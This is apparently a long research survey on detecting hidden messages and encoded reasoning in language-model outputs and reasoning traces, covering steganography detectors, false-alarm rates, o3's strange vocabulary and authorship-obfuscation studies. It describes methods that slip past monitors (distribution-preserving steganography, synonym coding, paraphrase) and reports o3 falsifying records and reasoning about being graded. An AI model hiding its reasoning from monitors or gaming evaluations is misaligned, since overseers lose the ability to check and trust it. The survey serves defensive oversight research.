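| Invisible characters | 1.000 | 104 of 104 | 104 of 104 |

The AUROC for all three methods together was 0.904, but this figure does not show how well detection worked for each method. At the cautious threshold, answers with synonym messages were flagged at the same rate as clean ones. Training a separate classifier only on synonym messages barely helped, with an AUROC of 0.738. The ten basic probability features alone reached an AUROC of 0.891 on wording, compared with 0.897 for all 17 features.

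The high score for token ranks is due in large part to a clumsy hiding method. About half of the time, the sender has to skip the model's most likely token, even where that token is almost certain. In the middle of a word, the second most likely token is usually a mistake. Dimgba and Williams print one stego text that contains "pro Crastination" and "schedulING". If a model gives its first choice 99% and its second 1%, using each half of the time produces a divergence of 0.64 nats at that position. Eight such positions reach the minimum total divergence that Cachin's bound requires for error rates of 1%, and a short answer can contain dozens.

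The cautious threshold missed half of these messages. One likely reason is the small number of clean texts. With only about a hundred, a threshold for 1% false positives depends on the one or two highest-scoring clean texts, so a single unusual one can raise it considerably.

Hiding a message with synonyms changes so little of the text that the detector may mostly be reacting to the original answer. In one case later in the experiment, the sender changed "crucial" to "important" in an answer about time management to hide one bit. All ten versions of the detector flagged the result at their sensitive thresholds, but nine also flagged the original answer.

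Dimgba and Williams also had another model rewrite the answers to destroy any hidden messages. This broke 103 of the 104 synonym messages when the model rewrote every answer, but only one when it rewrote just the answers flagged by the cautious detector, because the detector missed so many messages.

A sender who can choose a method will pick the one the detector misses. The three-digit door code from the earlier example needs ten bits, so sending it with synonyms would take three to ten answers. Dimgba and Williams also simulated a sender who switched between token ranks and synonyms whenever a message failed to arrive. Over 48 answers, this sender got 19 bits through in the last round, compared with 10 for one who never switched. The gain came from only six of the answers and wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

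### Text that follows the model's own probabilities

All of these methods distort the text. When a method leaves the model's distribution unchanged, a detector's expected accuracy on equal numbers of clean and stego texts is 50%, and experiments have found accuracy close to that. Yan and Murawaki generated 5,000 pairs of clean and stego texts with each of three language models, starting from the first ten words of web pages. They trained three classifiers to tell the clean texts from the stego texts, one based on BERT and two on RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT. For their own range-coding method and for SparSamp, the classifiers' accuracy ranged from 47.6% to 52.6%. Three human judges did no better, with accuracy from 46.6% to 50.6%.

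*STEALTH* reports a more thorough test. Its hiding method uses noise generated from a secret key to choose each token, while keeping every candidate's chance of being chosen equal to its normal probability. To anyone without the key, this looks like ordinary sampling. Models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families wrote comments on news articles, with 2,000 comments of each kind per family. RoBERTa's AUROC was within 0.007 of 0.5 in every comparison. A detector that had access to the source model and used its probabilities, token ranks and the probability integral transform scored between 0.48 and 0.52. The same detector scored between 0.48 and 0.54 when it compared two ways of sampling from the same model without hidden content.

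A result near 0.5 could also mean that the detector is weak, so the experiment included a hiding method with a known flaw. The method was arithmetic coding, which is closely related to range coding, with numbers rounded so coarsely that the probabilities come out wrong. With 200 texts of each kind, RoBERTa reached an AUROC of only 0.585 on Llama and 0.570 on Qwen, and its result on Gemma was not significant. Two of the three older classifiers never detected the flaw. The detector with access to the source model detected it in all three model families, with an AUROC of up to 0.67.

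Pooling the texts made detection far more powerful. Another test counted the tokens from the extremely improbable end of the model's distribution and compared the count with the number the model's probabilities predict. With all the texts combined, the count for the coarse coding was up to 385 standard deviations from the prediction. The test found no sign of *STEALTH*'s own method in about 880,000 tokens. But it flagged ordinary sampling with a standard software library, at 6.4 standard deviations, because the library's rounding makes the rarest tokens slightly too rare. Anyone who pools many traces will have to rule out harmless causes like this before concluding that a model is hiding something.

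Low detection accuracy doesn't prove that a hiding method leaves the model's distribution unchanged. *A high-capacity linguistic steganography based on entropy-driven rank-token mapping* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that also hides messages in token ranks, but more selectively than the one in StegoGuard-LM. Three bits of the message select one of the eight most likely tokens, but only where those eight have an entropy of at least 1.8 bits, out of a possible 3. Elsewhere the model samples normally, which avoids mistakes in the middle of words. Three trained classifiers reached accuracies between 48.6% and 57.2%, which Jiang and colleagues interpret as no better than guessing, although two of the three were above 54% on every dataset. Perplexity hardly helped to detect the messages either. It was between 5.5 and 5.8 for texts with hidden messages written by a Qwen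 model, compared with 5.6 for ordinary text.

The token ranks should reveal this method, because wherever the text carries hidden bits, the eighth most likely token appears as often as the most likely one. If the eight candidates have an entropy of 2 bits, choosing evenly among them produces a divergence of at least 1 bit (0.69 nats), more than three times that of the careless synonym writer. Jiang and colleagues' classifiers used only the words. A developer who ran the source model over the text and counted the ranks would probably find the message quickly.

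The results near 50% have two explanations. Yan and Murawaki's method and *STEALTH* have proofs that no practical detector can succeed without the key. Jiang and colleagues' method has no such proof, and the researchers probably tested it with the wrong detectors.

### Hiding methods absent from training

In all of these experiments, the trained classifiers had seen examples of the hiding method they were tested on, so no team measured accuracy on a method left out of training. Dimgba and Williams held out topics, which prevents a detector from scoring well just by recognising a subject but doesn't show how it would perform on a new carrier. They note that accuracy depends on which hiding methods the training data contains, and that a separate line of research tries to limit the loss of accuracy when test texts differ from training texts.

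Detection accuracy may well be low for content hidden through synonym choice. A classifier trained on token ranks learns to flag improbable tokens, and a well-chosen synonym is not improbable. The StegoGuard-LM detector failed on synonyms at the cautious threshold even though its training data included them.

The probability integral transform, the count of improbable tokens and Burrows's Delta need no stego examples, because they compare a text only with clean text or with the model's own probabilities. In principle, they can detect a previously unseen method as long as it changes the quantity they measure. This matters for reasoning traces because if a model invented its own code during training, the developer would have no labelled examples of it.

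### False alarms among a million traces

An alarm is worth little if hidden messages are rare. Suppose that a million traces include 100 with a hidden message, and that a detector has StegoGuard-LM's rates for token ranks at the cautious threshold. It flags 51/104 of the stego traces and 1/104 of the clean ones:

$$100\times\frac{51}{104}\approx 49\qquad\qquad 999{,}900\times\frac{1}{104}\approx 9{,}600$$

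About one alarm in 200 is real. Dimgba and Williams cite Stefan Axelsson, who showed in 2000 that the same arithmetic limits how useful computer intrusion alarms can be.

A flag is 51 times as likely on a trace with a hidden message as on a clean one, so it multiplies the odds of a hidden message by 51. The odds are 1 to 9,999 before a flag and about 1 to 196 after it. For messages hidden in synonyms, a flag doesn't change the odds. The sensitive threshold would catch all 100 messages hidden in token ranks, but it would also flag about 336,000 clean traces.

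These figures are very uncertain because the false-positive rate is based on one flagged answer out of 104. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.02% to 5.2%, which would mean between about 240 and 52,000 false alarms. At the low end, one alarm in six would be real. The detection rate is less uncertain, at roughly 39% to 59%.

For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could raise only 49 false ones, or about 1 in 20,000 clean traces. Demonstrating a rate that low would take about 60,000 clean traces with no false alarms. None of the experiments above used close to that many clean texts.

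A second check can help. Anwar and colleagues suggest screening traces with statistical tests that need little compute and saving more compute-intensive methods for the cases that need a closer look. If the second check had the same error rates as the first and their errors were independent, both would flag about 24 stego traces and 92 clean ones. About one in five of the traces flagged by both would then contain a hidden message, but three quarters of the hidden messages would be missed. Two detectors that both use token probabilities would do worse, since an oddly written clean trace is likely to fool both, so the second check should measure something different from the first.

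The calculation also assumes that the overseer judges every trace separately, instead of pooling the traces of each agent.

### Tests on reasoning traces

None of the accuracy figures in this section were measured on reasoning traces. Dimgba and Williams used ordinary answers, and *STEALTH* used comments on news articles. Yan and Murawaki had models continue web pages, while Jiang and colleagues had them continue encyclopedia text. Schulz and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning and had them hide information in their answers, to test whether models can hide information separately from whether they can control a trace. Some of their cover texts still resemble traces because the models were answering mathematics questions step by step.

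Reasoning traces could be easier or harder to check than the answers in StegoGuard-LM, which had at most 272 tokens. A trace can have many thousands, which helps a detector if the model hides something in every sentence but not if it hides one short message. A detector that flags improbable tokens might also raise many false alarms on a trace full of abandoned attempts and sudden corrections.

Skaf and colleagues monitored actual reasoning traces with a string search, but their models learned to avoid the forbidden strings.

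Anthropic has also tested real traces. According to Anwar and colleagues, it is the only leading AI company that has publicly reported tests to rule out encoded reasoning. Its test compares how well a second model learns from the original traces and from paraphrased ones. The test doesn't score individual traces, so it has no false-positive rate to compare with those above.

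## What counts as normal reasoning text

A detector that has no examples of hidden messages needs examples of normal text. These are hard to choose for AI reasoning because traces without hidden messages differ from model to model, change during training and sometimes look very strange.

### The circularity argument

Anwar and colleagues argue that the search for a reference is circular, because an overseer needs clean traces to help build a detector and needs that detector to certify the traces as clean. Someone who studies hidden messages in photographs can avoid this problem by taking new photographs, but an overseer has no equivalent option because only the reasoning model can produce its traces.

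The harm depends on how many of the collected traces hide a message. In the synonym example, a clean writer uses "begin" 80% of the time and a writer with a hidden message uses it 50% of the time. If one in ten reference traces hides a message, the reference figure for "begin" falls to 77%. The difference between a stego trace and the reference is then 0.154 nats per choice, down from 0.193 with a clean reference, so the overseer loses only about a fifth of the evidence. If every reference trace hides a message, the reference figure is also 50%, and the overseer can't tell them apart by this comparison.

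Circularity is therefore a serious problem only if the model hides content routinely. A model that had learned to reason in a private code might use it all the time, and an overseer could then detect the code only by comparing the model's reasoning with text written without it. That text could come from the base model, an earlier version of the same model, other models, or the same model on tasks where it has nothing to hide.

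### The base model

A base model is a network that has completed only the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text, most of it written by people. The reinforcement learning that might teach a model to hide things comes later, so a comparison with the base model should reveal any habits that this later training created, though many of them would be harmless.

The best-known examples of unusual reasoning text come from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti-scheming training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) includes samples of its traces, and *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) reprints some of them. One sample contains "But vantage illusions parted", followed by ten or more repetitions of "overshadows", "illusion" and "disclaim". The word "marinade" was 8,344 times as frequent in o3's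 traces on science questions as in normal human text. A comment on the blog post *The Unintelligibility is Ours* gives a figure as high as 60,000 for "overshadow". Base models write roughly as people do, so a test that compared word frequencies with a base model's would constantly flag o3's traces, whether or not they hid anything.

Some of o3's odd words also appeared in traces from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. According to the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, 0.55% of that model's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, 34 times the share for GPT-5. These words often made sense in the English sentences around them.

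A comparison with the base model could also miss a real code. A commenter on 1a3orn's post points out that common reinforcement learning methods penalise a model for moving far from its starting point, measured in KL divergence. This penalty would favour codes that barely change the original probabilities, which are hard to detect under Cachin's bound. The starting model may also already use a code. A comment on *The Unintelligibility is Ours* relays a statement by Anthropic that recent Claude models learned from the traces of earlier ones before reinforcement learning began, so they could have picked up any code an earlier model used.

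### Why traces become strange

Whether an alarm about "marinade" is false depends on why the word is there. 1a3orn lists six possible causes, which can occur together but lead to different predictions:

| Possible cause | Prediction |
|---|---|
| A more efficient private language | Deleting the odd words greatly reduces accuracy |
| A side effect of training, with no function | Deleting them makes little or no difference |
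| Filler that gets the model out of a rut | The odd words come in long blocks, and deleting them reduces accuracy somewhat |
| Deliberate concealment | The odd words are more common where the model expects people to check |
| Random drift | Training against odd words doesn't reduce accuracy |
| A clash between learned habits | The odd words appear mainly on unusual questions |

The word counts are evidence against deliberate concealment, the explanation that would worry an overseer most. In puzzles that tested its alignment, o3 had the most reason to expect scrutiny, but "marinade" was less frequent there (6,943 times its rate in human text) than on the science questions. A model that was hiding something could still produce this pattern by using its code words everywhere so that they gave nothing away, but 1a3orn considers this unlikely.

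There is also some evidence against a private language, though it comes from another model, DeepSeek V3.2, whose developers penalised long traces. *The Unintelligibility is Ours* reports that the model's sentences lose verbs and spaces as a trace goes on, but that the abbreviations don't save tokens. "Dog" is one token and "Dg" is two, and restoring the full words in a sample passage cuts it from 92 tokens to 89. The model also slips into Chinese now and then, sometimes using a wrong character that sounds the same as the right one. People make this mistake when they type Chinese phonetically, so the model is probably imitating people's hurried notes.

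o3's repetitions seem more like a side effect of training than like notes a person would write. If a model happens to repeat a word pointlessly and then gets the right answer, training reinforces the repetition along with the good reasoning. A commenter on 1a3orn's post quotes a Meta report that describes this in a coding model. Gibberish became rarer early in training because it usually lowered the reward, but it could increase later when some attempts that contained it succeeded.

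Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) looked at unreadable traces across several models. In a comment on 1a3orn's post, Jose favours a version of the side-effect explanation in which the words play no part in the reasoning but still help slightly, perhaps by giving the network more room to compute, as filler tokens can. Jose would expect models to do somewhat worse if the words were removed. This result would be hard to interpret, because the edited text may also hurt performance by being unfamiliar to the model.

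Anwar and colleagues report that Jose's study had a language model judge how illegible each trace was. A comment on *The Unintelligibility is Ours* cites scores of 4.59 for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, 4.30 for R1, 3.78 for QwQ and about 3.3 for models trained to imitate R1, where a higher score means less readable text. R1's score is surprising because DeepSeek trained it on readable reasoning to fix R1-Zero's style. The commenter, who had used R1 a lot, usually found its traces perfectly legible. Critics blamed the garbled text on the companies that hosted the models, but Jose disputed this. If the critics were right, some strange traces come from faulty software rather than from how the model reasons.

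### An earlier checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model partway through training. Two checkpoints make a fairer comparison than a finished model and its base model, because both checkpoints produce reasoning traces and differ only by the training between them.

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya followed o3 through part of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. At first it rarely wrote "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator". Later it used these words more often, and increasingly to refer to whoever or whatever might be checking or grading its work. These words are much less conspicuous than "disclaim" or "illusions", so Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to spot them.

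A program that compared word counts between the checkpoints could have found the rise in "scoreboard" without that work. But it would also have listed every other word that had become more common, and someone would still have had to read the passages to see that the meaning of "scoreboard" had changed.

Innocent changes between checkpoints can be large. Schoen writes in a comment on *The Unintelligibility is Ours* that the long repetitions in o3's traces seem to come almost entirely from later safety training. If so, comparing checkpoints from before and after that training would have raised a false alarm. Comparing a model with an earlier checkpoint also can't reveal a habit that the checkpoint already had. Using an even earlier checkpoint reduces this risk but adds more innocent changes.

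### Other models

Traces from a different developer's model are a poor reference for normal reasoning text, even though that model is unlikely to have learned the same private code. Models reason so differently that almost any trace would look abnormal compared with another model's.

Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, developed a method called LOT that describes these differences in words. A language model reads two models' traces on the same question and lists traits that distinguish them. It then marks which of these traits appear in other traces, and a simple classifier learns to predict from them which model wrote each trace. Whenever the classifier makes a mistake, the language model looks for more traits.

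Chen and colleagues collected 24,444 traces from 12 open models on mathematics, science and coding problems. LOT identified which of two models had written a trace with 80% to 100% accuracy when the models differed substantially in size, base model or specialism. For example, smaller models more often repeated the same reasoning without making progress, and a model specialised in code sometimes used Python functions to solve mathematics problems. Accuracy was lower for models of similar size or with the same base model. A closely related model is therefore a better match in style, but it is also more likely to share a hidden habit.

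Much cruder features can also distinguish one model's traces from another's. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on runs of three to five characters in traces on 90 mathematics and programming problems. The classifiers achieved an AUROC between 0.91 and 1.00 when comparing traces from six open models with reference traces from a different model. The AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.53 when comparing two halves of one model's own traces, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

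Final answers also carry a model's style. In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, Dietrich (2026) gave several models the same instructions for analysing political statements and trained a small classifier to identify which model family wrote each analysis. On statements outside the training data, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.978. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false positives, and has a maximum of 1.

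Perplexity does not reliably show what is normal for a given model. Panfilov and colleagues had seven open models score traces on 120 programming problems, and five of the seven assigned higher average perplexity to their own traces than to those of other models. This is probably because perplexity depends on how predictable a text is as well as on who wrote it, so another model's plain, repetitive reasoning can have lower perplexity than the scoring model's own. A detector that treated low perplexity as normal could therefore pass text from an outside source and flag the model's own reasoning with no hidden content.

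### The same model on harmless tasks

The remaining option is to use the suspected model's own traces from problems that give it no reason to hide anything. This reference handles o3's vocabulary well. Compared with o3's traces on science questions, "marinade" in an alignment puzzle is normal, so the analysis doesn't flag it.

Comparing traces requires closely matched tasks and conditions, because small differences can change a model's style. Panfilov and colleagues started Kimi-K3's traces with four words from a trace by an older model, Kimi-K2.5, and let Kimi-K3 write the rest. Their classifier distinguished these traces from Kimi-K3's usual ones with an AUROC of 0.91, even after they removed the first four words of every trace. Starting with four of a model's own words had almost no effect. Task length also matters, since long traces from DeepSeek V3.2 end in a terser style than short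 ones.

An overseer can control for some of this by changing only the model's incentive. In one test, OpenAI told the model that scoring above a certain threshold would block its deployment. In a second version, scoring below the threshold would block it. Reasoning about being evaluated increased significantly over training in the first version, where the model had a reason to do badly on purpose, but not in the second. The test measured what the model wrote about, but an overseer could compare word choice or sentence length in the same way. A difference would show that the incentive had changed the text, but not that the text contained hidden content.

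This design fails against a model that uses its code on every task, because the code would appear in its reasoning on both versions of the test. The design also requires the overseer to guess correctly which incentive would lead the model to hide something.

### Strange text and normal text

An imperfect reference leads a detector to flag strange text that hides nothing and to miss text that does hide something. Most of o3's repetitions probably hide nothing, so flagging them would be a false alarm. An overseer can reduce false alarms by adding the model's known quirks to the reference, but if one of those quirks later turns out to be a code, the detector will miss it.

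The second error is to accept text that looks normal but hides something, as in steganographic reasoning. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) call this "encoded reasoning" in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* and list it among three failures that can make a trace useless for monitoring. A language model that rates traces for strangeness is poorly suited to catching it. Anwar and colleagues note that such ratings assume hidden content will look anomalous, and propose comparing how useful a trace is to models that can decode it with how useful it is to models that can't.

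Developers can make traces look more normal by training on them, but this may replace the first error with the second. Jose warns that such training could make traces look more legible without making them more informative. OpenAI's post describes a test that tempted o3 to falsify records. Reasoning about oversight or grading appeared in 54.9% of traces late in reinforcement learning, but in only 2.7% from the released model, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about being graded. In the second case, the text would contain nothing to decode unless the model had switched to words that the monitor didn't recognise. Schoen and Nitishinskaya were still working on a way to distinguish the two explanations when they published the results.

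## What research on disguising authorship shows

Authorship attribution is the task of finding the candidate whose style best matches an unsigned text. Researchers usually have texts that each candidate certainly wrote, a reference that an overseer of reasoning traces may lack. The classic case is the *Federalist Papers*, 85 essays published anonymously in the late 18th century. James Madison and Alexander Hamilton both claimed 12 of them, and most studies of word use favour Madison.

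Authorship obfuscation means changing a text so that stylometry no longer points to its author. In 2006, Gary Kacmarcik and Michael Gamon estimated how much change the *Federalist Papers* would need. *Adversarial Stylometry* (Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt, 2012) reports that 14 changes per 1,000 words were enough to shift the attribution from Madison to Hamilton. But Kacmarcik and Gamon altered only the word counts, without writing sentences to match them.

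### Untrained writers against attribution software

Brennan and colleagues had people disguise their own writing. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept the 45 of 100 submissions that followed the instructions. Each participant supplied about 6,500 words of existing formal prose and wrote two new passages of about 500 words. In the first, they described their neighbourhood while hiding their style, with no advice on how to do it. In the second, they described their day in the style of Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road*, after reading an excerpt. The task took about an hour and paid up to five dollars.

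Three attribution systems then assigned the texts to candidate authors. One was a small neural network that used nine simple measures, such as average sentence length. Another compared the words in a text with those in each candidate's writing, and gave more weight to shared words with many synonyms, since choosing one of many alternatives reveals more about the writer. The third used 557 features, of which 403 were frequencies of function words.

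The third system was about 83% accurate on undisguised writing, even with all 45 candidates. When the writers hid their style, the first two systems did no better than guessing and the third did only somewhat better. Depending on the system, up to 67% of the imitations of McCarthy passed as his own work, although the system with 557 features made this mistake only about half as often as the others. Many writers had simply used shorter sentences and plainer words.

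*Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (2022) confirms these results but concludes that they overstate the effect of disguise. The original experiment had no control group and compared accuracy on the disguised passages with accuracy on ordinary formal prose, so some of the drop may have come from the change of topic. The replication randomly assigned new writers to describe their neighbourhood with or without an instruction to disguise their style. Both kinds of disguise still reduced accuracy to around 20% with ten candidates, where guessing would give 10%. Each group had only 17 to 27 writers.

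Brennan and colleagues also tried machine translation from English into German, Japanese or both, and back. Translating through both languages lowered the synonym-based system's accuracy only from 84.5% to 75%. Translating through one lowered the accuracy of two other systems from about 65% to between 44% and 59%. The translations often ruined the meaning. A line from *The Road* about how the things you put into your head stay there forever became "You are dead, that there always is set". In the replication, translation did help to hide an author, though less than either manual method.

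These writers had never studied stylometry and got no feedback from the systems they were trying to fool. The attribution systems had learned each author's normal habits, and the writers could change many of those habits at once with an hour of conscious effort.

### Recognising a false style

A disguise can hide a text's author and still be detectable. Kacmarcik and Gamon tested this on their altered *Federalist* data with a method called unmasking. A classifier learns to separate the suspect text from a candidate's known writing. The researcher then repeatedly removes the features that helped it most and retrains it. Accuracy falls slowly if different people wrote the texts, because many features distinguish them, but quickly if one person wrote both and disguised one, because only a few features differ.

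In *Detecting Hoaxes, Frauds, and Deception in Writing Style Online* (2012), Afroz, Brennan and Greenstadt looked for general signs of disguise that could be detected without a suspect. They trained a classifier with 707 features on regular, obfuscated and imitative passages by 68 writers, including volunteers from Mechanical Turk. Its overall F1 score was 0.966, but most of the passages were regular, and these raised the average. The classifier correctly labelled 86% of obfuscated passages and 83% of imitations, and mistook 1.5% of regular passages for disguised ones.

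The classifier may partly have learned to recognise the writing assignments. All the obfuscated passages described a neighbourhood, and all the imitations described someone's day in the third person. "She", "he", "her" and "herself" were among the 20 most useful features for spotting imitations, but one would expect honest writers to use these words in third-person stories too. Afroz and colleagues replied to this objection that features unrelated to content worked as well as content-related ones, but they counted function words, including these pronouns, as unrelated to content.

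The classifier was less accurate on new material. Afroz and colleagues collected 33 winning entries from contests for imitating Ernest Hemingway and William Faulkner. The classifier recognised 57.1% of these as imitations, though the only imitations in its training data were of McCarthy. A classifier trained on the contest material itself did much better, with an F1 of 0.874. The contest winners were also more skilled than the earlier volunteers. In a test with McCarthy, Hemingway and Faulkner as the possible authors, 84% of the Hemingway imitations and 67% of the Faulkner imitations were attributed to the author they imitated, compared with 47% of the volunteers' McCarthy imitations.

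The detector failed on a long-running hoax. Thomas MacMaster, an American man, wrote the blog *A Gay Girl in Damascus* as a Syrian woman named Amina Arraf. The detector flagged only 14% of the posts, which Afroz and colleagues attribute to chance. Ordinary attribution did better, assigning 54% of the blog posts to MacMaster when the candidates were him, his wife and "Amina". But it assigned him none of the posts he had written as Amina in an online discussion group.

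Identifying an author and noticing a disguise are therefore separate problems, and either can be solvable when the other is not. The volunteers' disguises defeated attribution but were fairly easy to notice. MacMaster's disguise went unnoticed, but attribution linked many of his posts to him because investigators already suspected him and had samples of his own writing.

A general detector of false style may not be possible. Gröndahl and Asokan (2019), in *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings*, reviewed experiments on many kinds of textual deception. They found that linguistic signs of deception in one collection of texts did not carry over to texts on different subjects, and suggested that deception itself leaves no stylistic trace independent of content.

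### Automated obfuscation

PAN, a series of competitions in text analysis, encouraged researchers to automate the disguise of authorship. The survey *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023) covers PAN's obfuscation tasks, which ran from 2016 to 2018. PAN judged obfuscated texts by three criteria. A text is safe if attribution no longer identifies the author, sound if it keeps the original meaning, and sensible if it reads well. In *Occluded Oculus*, Dilworth (2026) still evaluates obfuscation by nearly the same three criteria.

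A method can easily meet one criterion at the expense of the others. A page of random words is safe but neither sound nor sensible, and leaving the text unchanged has the opposite result. One PAN entry moved features such as sentence length and punctuation towards their averages across many authors. Its developers reported that splitting sentences and removing words helped hide the author but made the text much less sensible to a human reader. Another entry simplified texts by changing contractions, replacing words with synonyms and deleting remarks in parentheses.

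*A Girl Has No Name* (Mahmood, Ahmad and colleagues, 2019) describes Mutant-X, a program that searches for changes that disguise a text's author. It makes altered copies of the text by replacing words with similar ones and runs each copy through an attribution classifier. It keeps the copies that lower the classifier's confidence in the true author while staying close to the original meaning. It then alters and combines these copies, and repeats the process until the classifier attributes the text to someone else.

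Mutant-X reduced attribution accuracy by 12% to 64%, an average of 37%. On the same tests, three of the best PAN entries reduced it by an average of 14%. Mutant-X also preserved the meaning better. On METEOR, which measures similarity to the original from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.51 and the PAN entries averaged 0.38.

These results depend on access to the classifier that Mutant-X has to fool. Mutant-X did much worse when that classifier differed from the one used to prepare the text. The Mechanical Turk volunteers fooled three quite different systems without such access. This is probably because Mutant-X targets the particular words that one classifier relies on, while a person who switches to short, plain sentences changes the whole text.

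Knowing the detector can also help people disguise their writing. A program called Anonymouth shows writers which features of their text could identify them and suggests changes. Mahmood and colleagues mention a small trial in which eight of ten participants hid their authorship with its help.

### Detecting an automated disguise

Programs that replace words one at a time tend to leave awkward sentences. One such program, Mutant-X, turned a question about a book's first print run into "What was the ane print run?" Mahmood, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2020), in *A Girl Has A Name*, used this awkwardness to detect obfuscation. They used BERT or GPT-2 to estimate how likely each word was in its context. Original texts contained more high-probability words than obfuscated ones, a property they call smoothness. They then trained a classifier to tell smooth texts from less smooth ones.

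They tried 160 versions of this detector on texts from Mutant-X and two PAN entries. The best versions reached an average F1 of 0.87 over four sets of test texts. That average is somewhat optimistic, because they picked the best version for each set by its results on that same set. Half of the 160 versions scored 0.72 or less. The stylometric method that Afroz and colleagues had used on text disguised by people scored between 0.49 and 0.71 on the same four sets, so a detector that works on one kind of disguise can work poorly on another.

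Results also depended on the type of text. On short academic essays, the best detector found 85% of the obfuscated texts without flagging any of the 268 originals. On blog posts, it found 71%, and its reported precision implies that it flagged about 1.8% of the originals. If one blog post in a thousand were obfuscated, only about one in 27 flagged posts would be obfuscated.

The detectors' average error was 7% for the PAN entry that simplified texts, 48% for the one that moved features towards the average, and 72% for Mutant-X. The training data included all three programs, so unfamiliarity does not explain the high error for Mutant-X. Texts that had fooled an attribution system were somewhat easier to detect than obfuscated texts in general. For essays, the top F1 was 0.95 compared with 0.92, and for blog posts it was 0.83 compared with 0.77. The difference is probably because a successful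 disguise takes more changes, and each change can make the text less smooth.

Knowing which program an author used also makes it possible to undo much of the disguise. In *A Girl Has A Name, And It's ... Adversarial Authorship Attribution for Deobfuscation* (2022), Zhai, Rusert and colleagues collected 100 blog posts by each of 15 authors, so random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time. They ran the posts through the obfuscation programs Mutant-X and the PAN simplifier, then trained attribution systems on different mixtures of original and obfuscated posts.

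| Training posts | Accuracy on original posts | Accuracy on simplified posts | Accuracy on Mutant-X posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.7% | 50.7% | 44.3% |
| Simplified | 57.3% | 68.6% | 57.3% |
| Mutant-X | 72.0% | 48.5% | 75.7% |
| Simplified and Mutant-X | 68.3% | 63.9% | 69.0% |
| All three | 66.3% | 61.2% | 68.8% |

A system trained on posts rewritten by Mutant-X identified their authors almost as well as an ordinary system did for original posts. Mutant-X had therefore changed each author's style rather than removing it, and the 15 new styles were distinct enough for a classifier to learn.

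Training the attribution system on one program's output had mixed results when a different program had disguised the posts. Training on simplified posts raised accuracy on Mutant-X posts from 44.3% to 57.3%, but training on Mutant-X posts did not improve accuracy on simplified ones. Training on all three kinds of post also lowered accuracy on originals by about ten percentage points. Zhai and colleagues caution that this kind of training is of limited use if obfuscators keep switching to methods the system has never seen.

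### Language models as obfuscators

A language model can rewrite a whole passage in smooth prose, so it avoids the odd word choices that gave Mutant-X away. Shokri, Levitan and Levitan (2025), in *Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models*, tested such rewriting on film reviews, business reviews and blog posts by 25 people. For each person, they trained a BERT classifier to decide whether that person wrote a given text. They then asked GPT-4 and a small version of Llama 3.1 to paraphrase the texts to hide the author while keeping the meaning.

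The classifiers' average F1 fell from 0.94 on the original texts to 0.63 on GPT-4's paraphrases and 0.50 on Llama's. The F1 of a simpler classifier that used stylometric features fell from 0.90 to 0.54 and 0.41, respectively. Llama, the smaller model, may have hidden authors better because it changed the texts more. Shokri and colleagues did not measure how much of the meaning survived, so Llama's paraphrases may also have preserved less of it.

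The effect varied widely between authors, which the averages don't show. Llama's paraphrases lowered the F1 for one film reviewer from 0.99 to zero, but for another only from 0.98 to 0.84. With GPT-4, the score for a third reviewer stayed at 0.98. A statistical test suggested that with Llama the authors fell into separate groups, some well hidden and others barely hidden. Shokri and colleagues then found the feature that most clearly identified each author and told the models to change it. This worked better than the general instruction and made the results somewhat more even across authors.

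The classifiers in this experiment were trained only on original texts, like the unprepared system in the table above. Training on paraphrases might restore some of their accuracy, as it did for Mutant-X. But GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 are much less capable than current models, which can probably follow instructions about style more closely.

A paraphrase by a language model can also reveal that someone has altered the text. Shokri and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found that language models impose their own recognisable style on whatever they rewrite. Rao, Mohamed and colleagues (*Two Birds with One Stone*, 2025) trained classifiers to recognise machine-written text and name the model that wrote it. The classifiers learned to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT's much more easily than ChatGPT's from that of another model, GPT4All. The researchers also report that their system is robust against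 deliberate obfuscation.

But a machine-written style is weak evidence that an author is trying to stay anonymous. Many people use language models to correct grammar or polish their prose, and their texts may look much like those of someone hiding their identity.

Some disguises don't alter the wording. Dilworth combined several techniques, including rewriting by a small language model, and found that the most effective one changed characters in ways readers can't see. The test used altered versions of a single essay, so it is weak evidence of how well the method works in general. Dilworth also lists several routine text-cleaning methods that would undo these changes. The technique is similar to the use of invisible characters in the StegoGuard-LM experiment, where a simple scanner found them every time.

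### A disguised author and a model that hides its reasoning

A model that rewords its reasoning is much like a disguised author, because both keep the meaning of a text and change how it is expressed. The PAN criteria also fit a reworded trace, which is safe if the monitor doesn't flag it, sound if the model can still use it, and sensible if it reads like an ordinary trace. A monitor that only counts words or searches for suspicious phrases will probably fail against rewording, as the attribution systems failed against the volunteers.

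People who disguise their authorship, however, only need to hide who wrote the text, so readers can still understand it. A model that rewords its reasoning has to hide the meaning from the monitor while still being able to use it. Safety (avoiding detection) and soundness (preserving meaning) therefore conflict directly, because a monitor that can interpret the text as well as the model can will detect the plan.

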